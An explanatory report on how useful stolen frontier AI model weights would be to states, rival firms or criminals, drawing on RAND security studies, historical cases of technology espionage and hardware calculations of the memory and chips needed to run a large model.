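# What Rival States, Firms and Criminal Groups Could Do with Stolen AI Model Weights

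## What stolen weights contain and what they leave out

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude can have a trillion weights. Together with code that runs them, the weights reproduce the model's behaviour. They are stored in files, which anyone with access can copy. Governments and security researchers therefore worry that a rival state, a competing company or a criminal group might steal the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time.

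Stolen weights spare a thief the work of training a model, but the thief still needs chips to run it, engineers to keep it running, and much of the software and know-how around it. Potential thieves differ enormously in how much of this they already have, so the same file could be worth a great deal to a government-backed laboratory and close to nothing to five criminals with a rented server. No leading laboratory has publicly documented such a theft in detail, so the evidence on its consequences is indirect. It comes from hardware calculations, the history of stolen technology, and what people have managed to do with openly released models.

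### The file and the cost it spares

A weight file stores its numbers in rectangular blocks called tensors. Each tensor has a shape, say 8,000 rows by 8,000 columns, and usually a name that marks its place in the model. A file of a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the US research institute RAND, put frontier models in the terabyte range.

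Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A tokenizer first cuts the input text into tokens, fragments of about three-quarters of a word, and gives each a number. Chips then pass these numbers through the model's layers, multiplying them by the weights at each layer. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reply of a thousand tokens takes roughly a thousand passes. The chips read weights from memory on each pass, so memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) often limits how fast a model produces text. Serving means running inference reliably for many users or agents at once. Agents are models that use software tools to work through long tasks.

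Training uses the same multiplications, but over trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights after each batch. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND study's first author, said such costs were still rising rapidly. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to protect weights while a model is in service, describes the weights as this accumulated investment in "compact, executable form".

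Running a model is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimates that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. (The study also converts this to $0.0065 per word, but by its own ratio of words to tokens that should be per thousand words.) At half a cent per thousand, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would buy about 16 trillion tokens of output, far more than most thieves could use. But the estimate presumably assumes that an operator keeps a large stock of chips busy. A thief whose machines are idle half the day would pay more per token. The per-token price also doesn't reflect the minimum hardware a thief needs, since the whole model has to fit in memory to run at a useful speed.

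### What the file leaves out

A bare weight file may lack any of the following.

| Missing part | What it does | Where a thief could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture code | Sets out which calculations the chips do with the weights, and in what order | Partly from names and shapes in the file, partly from published designs |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into numbers and back | Often from the same folder as the weights |
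| Optimised serving software | Spreads the model over many chips and handles many requests at once | From public software, with a loss of speed |
| Agent tools and instructions | Let the model search, run code and work through long tasks | From public substitutes that fit less well |
| Optimizer state | Keeps running averages for each weight during training | Not from the file, but a new training run builds it up again |
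| Training data | Supplies the text, worked examples and practice tasks | From public sources in part; the rest stays with the developer |
| Training methods | Determine how the developer turned data and chips into this model | Mostly from the developer's code, documents and staff |

A thief can't run the model without knowing its architecture, but can work out much of it from the shapes of the tensors. The tensor that takes in the tokens has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and its width is the width of the model. The number of repeated blocks is the number of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, the thief can also count the experts. Other design choices may not appear in the tensors, such as the activation function (a simple formula applied between multiplications) and the number of experts that handle each token.

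Contributors to a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, disagreed about how hard it would be to guess what the weights leave out. One expected that a thief could try each standard activation function and keep whichever scored best, provided every layer used the same one. Another estimated that the work would take between "many person-months" and "millions of person-years", depending on how many novel features the developer had built in.

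Where the effort falls in that wide range depends largely on whether the thief can check each guess separately. Suppose ten choices are unknown and each has four plausible options. If each right guess improves the model's predictions a little, forty trials are enough. If the output stays gibberish until all ten are right, the thief faces about a million combinations. For a design close to published ones, it seems more likely that the thief can check guesses separately, which would put the effort near the bottom of the range. A kind of layer that nobody outside the laboratory has seen could take much longer to work out.

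A thief might also end up with a copy that runs but performs poorly. One contributor to the forum thread called language models "weirdly resilient", meaning that a small mistake in the reconstruction might show up only as worse answers. Another recalled that Google's Gemma model took a fair amount of effort to get working properly, even though outsiders had a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. If the developer sells access to the stolen model, the thief can compare its answers with the copy's to find the fault. The thief can't make that comparison if the model is unreleased, which was the case the thread discussed.

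RAND sees a missing architecture as less of a problem. It says a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and that laboratories find the architecture harder to secure than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and many more employees need to know it. Contributors to the thread similarly said that whoever can take the weights can very likely take some of the code as well. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and the thread on its contributors' experience, and neither reports an attempt with a real weights file. Still, a missing architecture would probably delay competent engineers but seriously hinder only people who have never built a model.

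Public software fills several of the other gaps, since free serving programs already handle many published designs. A thief without the tokenizer would face something like a substitution cipher with tens of thousands of symbols or more, which the statistics of ordinary language would help to solve. Lacking the developer's own serving code would be a bigger problem, because tuning for particular chips determines how many tokens each chip produces per hour. A model trained to use tools in one format may also handle another format clumsily, so the same weights can make a weaker agent for the thief than for the developer.

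The optimizer state matters only to someone who wants to continue training the model. In a common training method, this state includes two running averages for every weight, so a full training checkpoint is several times larger than the weights alone. Developers have no reason to put the optimizer state on the machines that serve customers, and people who further train openly released models usually do without it.

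A thief cannot recover the training data from the weights, apart from passages that the model memorised. RAND notes that developers often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a rich rival could assemble something similar, though without the developer's selection or the material it commissioned. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), locates the developer's methods in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, though it grants that the weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The same study reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the victim of a theft could train an equally good model sixteen months later with a quarter of the computing power,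 while the thief would still have the old model and little idea of how the victim had made the improvement.

### Running, adapting and improving a stolen model

How much these gaps matter depends on what the thief wants to do. RAND calls it "eminently feasible" to abuse a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring, and lists only two prerequisites, the architecture and enough computing power for inference. Those are sufficient for the least demanding use, simply running the model. But the computing power required depends on the scale of use, and a thief who has enough to ask the model a few questions a day may have far too little to run thousands of agents around the clock.

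A thief who wants to adapt the model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small amount of data to change its behaviour or specialise it, for instance in a language or a body of technical documents that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning also requires suitable data, people who can tell whether the result is better, and usually more memory than inference. The thief would have more work to do if they had stolen only a base model, which has been through the large first training stage but has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or act as an agent. A base model would be very good at continuing text, but the thief would have to do the later tuning alone.

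A thief could build a better model from the stolen one through continued training, which is further training at large scale, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The thief could also use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Anyone can collect outputs from a public service for this purpose, but someone with a copy of the model gets unlimited output and can see the score of every possible next token. Both approaches require data, methods and a large stock of chips. (Analysts measure such stocks in H100-equivalents, or H100e, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak calculating speed.) The stolen file contains none of these, so it helps least with building a better model, which is the most ambitious use.

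Absorptive capacity, a term from research on how firms learn, is the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge or technology. A thief with high absorptive capacity has a short adaptation time, which is the time between getting the weights and putting the model to productive use.

### Ability to steal and ability to use

Four possible holders of a stolen model cover most of the range:

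- A state-backed lab is an AI developer with a large chip stock, expert staff and the support of its government. An intelligence service can do the stealing and leave the rest to the lab.
- A rival firm has engineers and chips too, perhaps fewer, but no spies of its own, and it has a lot to lose if customers or courts find out.
- A weaker state may have excellent hackers and little to run a model on. RAND cites allegations that North Korea invests around $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations.
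- A small criminal group has a few people, some rented machines and probably no experience of serving a large model.

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity" into five categories, OC1 to OC5. These range from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced nation-state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study. The middle category, OC3, includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. For each category, RAND's experts scored how likely an operation was to succeed at each of 38 lines of attack.

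The scale therefore ranks the ability to steal. It doesn't measure how many AI chips an attacker owns or whether anyone on the team has ever served a model. The ability to steal weights roughly matches the ability to use them for a small criminal group, which belongs towards the bottom of the scale, and for a state-backed lab, which can draw on OC5 with its government's help. For the other attackers, the two abilities differ. A weaker state's hackers may rank high even though the country has hardly any AI chips. A rival firm may own thousands of chips but have no skill at stealing weights.

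Current defences probably stop only less capable attackers. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarises a *Financial Times* report that put both companies at or below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, each of which describes the defences needed against a matching category of attacker. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that the *Financial Times* relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the claim. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3, and Anthropic had conceded in an earlier risk report that its protections would not hold against sophisticated insiders and state hackers with advanced methods. If these assessments are right, a state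 is most likely to steal the weights first. Criminals would more probably get them through a later leak or sale, so they would not need the skill to steal them.

### The public record of thefts

By 2024, RAND knew of one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their day. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked.

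In letters sent in April 2026 (Senator Banks's office, 2026), US Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks asked AI firms whether they could robustly secure their weights against Chinese actors. The senators also asked how many people had privileged access to weights or "weight-adjacent assets", a phrase that presumably covers some of what a weight file alone lacks. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes similar questions to Amazon.

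Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, followed with letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally, and details of their defences. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters story, Alper wrote that few thefts of weights had come to light, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese firms such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

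Khanna's letters warn that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Both warnings confuse having the weights with being able to use them. This is an easy mistake to make because people often use "weights" to mean more than the parameters. Alper explains weights as the exact parameters and the code that make a model work, and a participant in the forum thread concluded that knowledgeable people who talk about stealing the weights are including the other necessary parts.

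The short list of known cases is weak evidence that few thefts have happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Whether a theft becomes public also depends on what the thief does with the model. A group that sells access to a stolen model has to advertise, while a state can run its copy on a closed network for years, so the public record probably over-represents leaks and careless thieves.

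## Theory and historical studies of stolen technology

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, so the best evidence on how thieves use stolen technology comes from companies, weapons programmes and Cold War espionage. Much of it suggests that stolen technology is most valuable to those who could nearly have developed it themselves. But in most of these cases the thief still had to manufacture something, whereas stolen weights are already a finished product.

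### Why borrowers need knowledge of their own

Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows, because people learn by linking new facts to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal.

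Cohen and Levinthal extended this to companies. A firm that does its own research produces inventions and, as a by-product, becomes better at using other people's research. Running a factory has a similar effect, since people with production experience can tell which outside methods would help them. By this argument, a firm that neglects a field early may never catch up, because it lacks the knowledge to judge or use later advances.

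A firm also needs more than one expert to use outside technology. Many organisations rely on a "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that those colleagues still need enough background to act on what they are told. An engineer who has deployed large models would therefore be more useful to a rival AI firm than to a criminal group in which nobody else understands the work.

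In 2002 the management scholars Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided absorptive capacity into two parts. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire and understand outside knowledge. Realised capacity is the ability to combine that knowledge with one's own and produce something useful. An organisation can have plenty of the first and little of the second, as in the extreme case of a weaker state with excellent hackers and few AI chips.

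In his adoption-capacity theory, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Expensive innovations spread to rich states, while those that require major organisational change favour young, flexible organisations. Horowitz tested the organisational part of the theory on 233 terrorist groups and found that more recently founded groups were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. In *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz's "Adoption Capacity"*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli objected that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic had formed after the 11 September 2001 attacks, so circumstances might explain the pattern as well as flexibility does. They agreed that organisation matters for military innovations in general. Running a frontier model at scale is expensive,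 so on Horowitz's theory a criminal group's flexibility would not make up for its lack of chips.

### Complexity and the limits of imitation

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) later made the most detailed case against easy copying. They argued that a latecomer can save time and money by copying the leader's weapons only if it can build up the necessary industry fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads before the weapon is obsolete. This challenged a common assumption in international relations that latecomers generally have this advantage. Both conditions held around 1900, but the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

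A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new component can interfere with others. If any two could clash, n components would have n(n − 1)/2 possible clashes, or about 45,000 for 300 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most components never interact, so engineers have far fewer clashes to deal with than this, but a thousandfold increase in parts can still create far more than a thousand times as many possible faults.

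The parts also have to be more precise. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can ruin a stealth aircraft's low radar visibility. Software adds more room for error. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million.

According to the Gillis, complexity has also made the necessary industrial skills more specific. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, because cars and aircraft required much the same tools and skills to make. A carmaker today could not do the same with a stealth fighter. During the Cold War, Soviet spies obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

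Even a country with the right machines may lack what the Gillis call tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. An engineer who has worked for thirty years may recognise that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why. This knowledge is also spread among many people. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first American stealth aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what the team knew.

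Two of the Gillis' examples involve no theft, because the United States was trying to reproduce its own technology and had legal access to all the surviving records. It repeatedly failed to reproduce Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and almost all the experts had left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. In the second example, the US Air Force commissioned a study of what it would cost to restart production of its F-22 stealth fighter, six years after stopping it. The estimate was about $10 billion, a quarter of what the original aircraft had cost to procure.

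In an interview with Gady, a journalist at *The Diplomat*, Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date, omit technical details or contain instructions that an outsider can't understand. They may also fail to explain how to produce certain materials or fit the parts together. He still thought that having the designs was much better than not having them.

### From the Dreadnought to the stealth fighter

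The Gillis tested their argument on Imperial Germany and China, two rising powers that tried to match the leading weapon of their day. They chose China's stealth fighter because conditions seemed to favour the imitator. China had a faster-growing economy than Germany, more money for its armed forces and far better access to foreign technology. If espionage and globalisation made copying easy, China should have done better than Germany.

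In 1906 Britain began a new era in naval warfare with HMS Dreadnought, a fast battleship armed with large long-range guns. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had little more than a decade of experience in building advanced ones. Its navy had also ignored intelligence about the new design and held back research on turbines. Germany still produced comparable ships within three to five years. By 1910–11 German firms were making modern turbines without foreign partners, and six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp protected about as well as eight inches from a British competitor. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British guns hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and German guns with 2.3 per cent.

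China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had access to an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and Russian engineers had helped it for years with an older type of fighter. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. The resulting aircraft, the J-20, entered service in 2017. The Gillis judged it inferior to the F-22 in shape, engines and probably electronics. China spent about $22 billion developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, but an engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015, and engineers reportedly could not find the cause.

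Copying did not save much money either. The Gillis cite estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22. The saving is about 16 to 30 per cent (they give 14 to 20) on an aircraft they considered worse and unfinished. Their account ends in early 2019, so their assessment of Chinese engines may be out of date. They claimed only that China could not catch up at a fraction of the usual time and cost, not that it would fail.

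The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber falls between these two cases. Here the Soviet Union had the aircraft itself. In the usual account, three B-29s that were damaged or short of fuel landed near Vladivostok in 1944. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war against Japan, kept them, and Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the plane. Tupolev's engineers dismantled one bomber, flew another and kept the third for reference.

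The Soviet engineers who copied the American B-29 bomber had every part in front of them but still had to work out how to make each one. American mills rolled aluminium to thicknesses in inches and Soviet mills in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose the nearest available sheet and recalculate strength and weight. They fitted Soviet engines and guns. Even with a complete example and a large aircraft industry, the Soviet Union took about three years to reach the first flight of the copy, the Tu-4, in 1947. Its factories went on to build more than 800. A country without such an industry could only have flown the three captured bombers until the spare parts ran out. By the time the Tu-4 was in service, jet fighters were making propeller-driven bombers vulnerable.

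### Objections to the comparison

Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in *International Security* that includes the Gillis' reply. The political scientist Robert Farley objected in *The Diplomat* that the Dreadnought was the wrong comparison for a stealth fighter. Britain had built it largely by recombining existing technologies, and Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun battleship first but built theirs more slowly. Farley considered precision-guided munitions a better modern equivalent, and China seems to have mastered those more effectively than stealth.

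This seriously weakens the Gillis' test. Their comparison changes both the period and the kind of technology, so it can't separate the effect of modern technology's greater complexity from that of China's choice of an exceptionally hard weapon to copy. Farley also observed that many countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles if they choose to. Export controls and treaties may limit the spread of these weapons more than technical difficulty does. He suspected that legitimate trade, in which the seller cooperates, spreads military technology better than hacking does.

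In the second part of *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis addressed another of Farley's points, that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. They replied that one still needed to explain why stealth has spread so little when the underlying physics dates from the nineteenth century. When Gady asked about other criticism, Mauro Gilli said the most common objection was that a determined government will find a way. He answered that determination cannot replace experience, and that China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s.

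That reply holds for jet engines, but it doesn't refute Farley's distinction between hard and easy technologies. The Gillis' theory applies to a theft only to the extent that using the stolen technology requires rare skills, and the skills required vary greatly between a fighter and a missile.

A weapon that works may also give its owner less than expected. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) reports a US Air Force analysis arguing that China attributes American success with stealth to advanced technology. According to the analysis, the success came from using stealth aircraft as one part of integrated air warfare. The US Air Force has an interest in this conclusion, which credits the skill of the service's own people, but China could hardly have learned that skill from stolen aircraft designs.

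### How China absorbs foreign technology

According to Tai Ming Cheung, who studies China's defence industry, Chinese policy sets out four steps for turning foreign technology into the country's own products: introduce, digest, absorb and re-innovate (*The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research, Development*, 2014). These steps correspond closely to Zahra and George's components of absorptive capacity.

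China introduces technology through imports, joint ventures, recruitment, published research and espionage. Digestion means analysing the material and getting it to people who can use it. A 2006 assessment counted around 400 centres with about 50,000 staff doing this work. Most of what they analyse comes from open sources, and one study cited by Cheung estimated that such sources could meet at least 80 per cent of the demand for technical information. Probably only the military part of the system has access to classified intelligence. In the absorption step, laboratories and engineering centres combine foreign and Chinese technology. Re-innovation then turns the result into a new product, and Cheung identified precision manufacturing as a bottleneck in this step.

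His brief shows how much work can remain between a successful theft and a finished weapon. Hackers do part of the first step. The other three require institutions that a government has to build and fund over many years, and a criminal group has nothing comparable. Officials who want to protect a stolen secret also have to keep it from many of the engineers who could use it.

Cheung is more impressed by the results than the Gillis are. He suggests that access to former Soviet factories and engineers in the 1990s may have helped parts of China's defence industry advance by a generation or more. In *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development*, Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano (2019) go further, arguing that foreign technology and an improving ability to absorb it did more than anything else to revive the industry. Stolen technology can move an industry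 forward by a generation and still leave it behind the leader, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cheung and his co-authors measure China mainly against its own past, while the Gillis measure it against the best American aircraft.

The Soviet record is also mixed. Cheung and colleagues cite a 1985 CIA assessment that drew on classified Soviet documents and found that Western technology benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s. The CIA judged that stolen technology could shorten a late-stage project by up to two years and an early-stage one by up to five. Yet The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends. Both can be true, since engineers may finish one weapon sooner by copying a part without learning how to design the weapon's successor.

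### What East German spies brought home

Historians tend to write about the spectacular successes and failures of espionage, so case studies can't show what it is worth on average. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson avoided this problem by using the files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security. A database that happened to survive the fall of the Berlin Wall recorded 189,725 pieces of information from informants abroad between 1970 and 1989. Each entry gave the date of receipt, the informant's code name and keywords describing the content.

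In their working paper *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. They then tested whether larger inflows of stolen information to an industry preceded a narrowing of the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They allowed for both countries' own research and for how far behind the East German industry had started.

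The inflow of information narrowed the productivity gap between West and East Germany. An increase of one standard deviation in the inflow (a typical difference between a normal and a high value) reduced the logarithm of the productivity ratio by 6.9 percentage points. Because the Stasi may have steered its spies towards industries that were about to improve anyway, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of informants. Both analyses found somewhat larger effects. They also looked for an effect on the gaps between West Germany and other developed countries, which had not received the information, and found none.

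It is more certain that espionage helped East Germany than how much it helped overall. The working paper put West Germany's average productivity lead in 1989 at 189 per cent and estimated that it would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. That implies East German productivity would have been only about 2 per cent lower relative to West German productivity. The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), raised the figure to 13.3 per cent. Even by the higher estimate, most of the gap remained after twenty years of spying on a neighbour that spoke the same language.

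Relatively few high-quality items produced most of the gains. The effect was also especially large in industries that were already close to the West German level, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts. Both findings matter for AI because a frontier model's weights would be a single item of exceptional quality, and a thief who already trains competitive models would be well placed to exploit them. But the Stasi mostly collected knowledge that engineers had to apply in factories, so the East German pattern is better evidence about improving a stolen model than about running one.

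Industries that received more stolen information filed fewer patents, which suggests that the spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. In an article that OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis had gone further and judged the Stasi's scientific espionage a failure, because the secrecy of spying conflicts with the openness that good research requires. The same article recounts that East Germany reverse-engineered IBM's successful 360 computer but had much more trouble developing an advanced memory chip.

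Glitz and Meyersson disagree with Macrakis about whether the gains from stolen technology outweighed the damage to research, since they measured real gains even after research suffered. Their study can't show the longer-term effects, because East Germany ceased to exist in 1990. A country that spends two decades copying may be worse off later for having neglected its research, as Cohen and Levinthal would expect.

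### Blueprints, bombers and weight files

The stolen objects in these cases differ in how much work the thief still has to do.

| What the thief has | Needed before first use | Needed for another copy | Needed for a better version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprints of a jet | A specialised industry and the know-how that drawings omit | The same industry | Design experience |
| A captured bomber | Fuel, a crew and spare parts | Factories that can make every part | Design experience |
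| A model's weights | Chips, code that runs the model and people to operate it | A file transfer, plus chips to run the copy | Training methods, data and many more chips |

Much of the Gillis' argument concerns the work of turning a design into a functioning machine. Someone who only wants to run a stolen model can skip that work, because training has already adjusted a trillion weights to one another and an exact copy preserves every adjustment. The developer's tacit knowledge of how to make the model therefore no longer protects it. The thief also doesn't need to understand why the model works, just as a pilot can fly a captured bomber without knowing how the manufacturer cast the engine.

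The Gillis quote Emily Goldman and Richard Andres, who thought that rivals could quickly imitate software because it requires neither much capital nor a huge industry, and Horowitz, who warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable". The Gillis disagreed, largely because the software in a fighter has to work perfectly with that particular aircraft. Their objection applies much less to a model that runs on chips similar to the developer's. Goldman and Andres' reasoning also fits frontier AI imperfectly, because the software is easy to copy but running it at scale takes a great deal of capital.

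Chips are the first remaining barrier. A laboratory can usually switch a large stock of AI chips from one model to another, which is not true of the machinery for a stealth fighter. A laboratory that already serves its own large model is roughly where Rolls-Royce was in 1914, with equipment and skills it can use for a related product. In running a stolen model, its position is closer to Germany's in trying to match the Dreadnought than to China's in trying to match the F-22. A country without enough chips has to buy, rent or make them. Making advanced chips requires the sort of precision manufacturing that the Gillis expect imitators to struggle with, so China's existing chip stock matters more for the near future than its plans for new factories.

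The thief also has to operate the model, which takes engineers as well as people who can decide what to use it for, connect it to the right data and notice when its answers are wrong. The Gillis expected that countries would have to invest in many disciplines and go through much trial and error before they could integrate AI into weapons. Using a stolen model for ordinary programming or translation would be easier, because many organisations already use other models for those tasks.

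The older theories apply most strongly to improving a stolen model. Tupolev's engineers had to work out how to make each part of the B-29, so copying it taught them something about building bombers. Copying a file teaches a thief almost nothing about training a model, so the thief still lacks the experience that the developer's staff gained from failed experiments. A laboratory that has trained similar models has some of this experience and may learn a lot from examining a better one.

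Unlike a captured bomber, a capable stolen model might help the thief deploy it and develop its successor, because it can write software and explain technical literature. The thief would first have to get it running, and someone would have to judge whether its suggestions were any good. None of the historical cases can show how much this would help.

It is also unclear whether a stolen model would displace the thief's own research, as espionage did in East Germany. A laboratory that stopped training its own models and relied on theft would lose the experience it needs to exploit the next stolen model. It might avoid much of that loss if it used the stolen model as a tool and kept training its own. Criminal groups do no such research and already depend on others to produce the next model.

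## Calculations of the hardware needed to run a stolen model

Analysts can calculate the minimum hardware needed to run a stolen model from the model's size and the chips' specifications. A thief with inexperienced engineers would need more than this minimum.

Leading developers don't disclose the sizes of their models, so this section uses as an example a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights that uses about 50 billion of them for each token. It is somewhat more demanding to run than Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that also has 1 trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token. Much of the arithmetic below adapts estimates of what it takes to run Kimi K2.6 from *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

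### Fitting the model into memory

The example model takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits. A standard server holds eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The 8-bit version just fits on one server, with 128 gigabytes to spare. The 4-bit version would leave 628 gigabytes free on that server, or 64 gigabytes free on four chips. Storing weights in 4 bits rounds them more coarsely and can make the answers worse, although some developers prepare their models for it.

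Every running session needs some of the spare memory. As the model processes a text, it calculates intermediate results for each token and stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.6's cache takes about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, or 35 kilobytes per token. If the example model needs the same, a session of 27,000 tokens, typical for a coding agent, takes about 1 gigabyte, and a session of a million tokens takes 35. Only three sessions of a million tokens would fit beside the 8-bit model on one server. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, so a model with a less compact cache could need several times as much memory.

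Agents use a lot of this memory because they repeatedly reread their earlier work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85 per cent of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. Caching avoids most of the calculation, but the operator still has to store the results.

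A model with 5 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes at 8 bits per weight and need at least five H200 servers. At 4 bits, it would take up 2.5 terabytes and need at least three. One rack of Nvidia's newer GB300 system links 72 chips with 20.7 terabytes of memory between them, enough for either version and thousands of sessions.

### Why a small user pays more per token

A model handles a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input at once, which keeps the chips busy calculating. It then writes its reply one token at a time, at a speed usually limited by memory bandwidth.

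An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, so a server of eight can read about 38. If the server handles a single session at 8 bits, it reads 50 gigabytes of weights for each new token, which limits it to about 770 tokens a second. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition per token, or 100 billion operations in total. Eight H200s can perform roughly 16 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for 160,000 tokens a second. Their arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99 per cent of the time while the weights are being read.

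The operator can use this idle capacity by running many sessions together, because the chips can use each weight for every session that needs it before reading the next one. The table assumes 8-bit weights and sessions of 27,000 tokens.

| Sessions at once | Weights read per pass | Session memory read per pass | Data read per token written | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 GB | 1 GB | 51 GB | about 1,000 GB |
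| 100 | about 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 11 GB | 1,100 GB |
| 1,000 | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 2 GB | 2,000 GB |

With 100 sessions, the tokens use different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights on every pass. Sharing therefore cuts the reading per token only to about a fifth, compared with about a ninetieth in a model of the same size that used all its weights for every token. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) draws the same conclusion about the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. It finds that mixture-of-experts models need many more users to reach the same economy of scale as models that use all their weights. The operator then has to spread the model over more than one server to have enough memory for all those users.

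Sessions share the model's weights, but each needs its own cache, which limits the savings from running many sessions at once. At 1,000 sessions, the chips already read as much cache data as weight data. Long agent sessions are therefore expensive even for a large operator.

Real systems are much slower than these ceilings because the chips have to exchange intermediate results and every pass involves some fixed delay. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs, it found that systems achieved only about 30 per cent of their nominal memory bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds on each pass. With those figures, a single session on the H200 server would run at roughly 110 tokens a second instead of 770.

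Tests confirm that a server produces far more tokens when many sessions share it. In *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a small vendor's test of DeepSeek V3.1 on eight H20 chips, the server wrote 38 tokens a second for one session, 70 for two and 865 for 64. The server costs the same to rent in each case, so a token cost about 22 times as much with one session as with 64. The difference can be larger on better hardware. NVIDIA says in *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* that a server with eight of its newer Blackwell chips can write over 250 tokens a second for one user, or over 30,000 in total for many.

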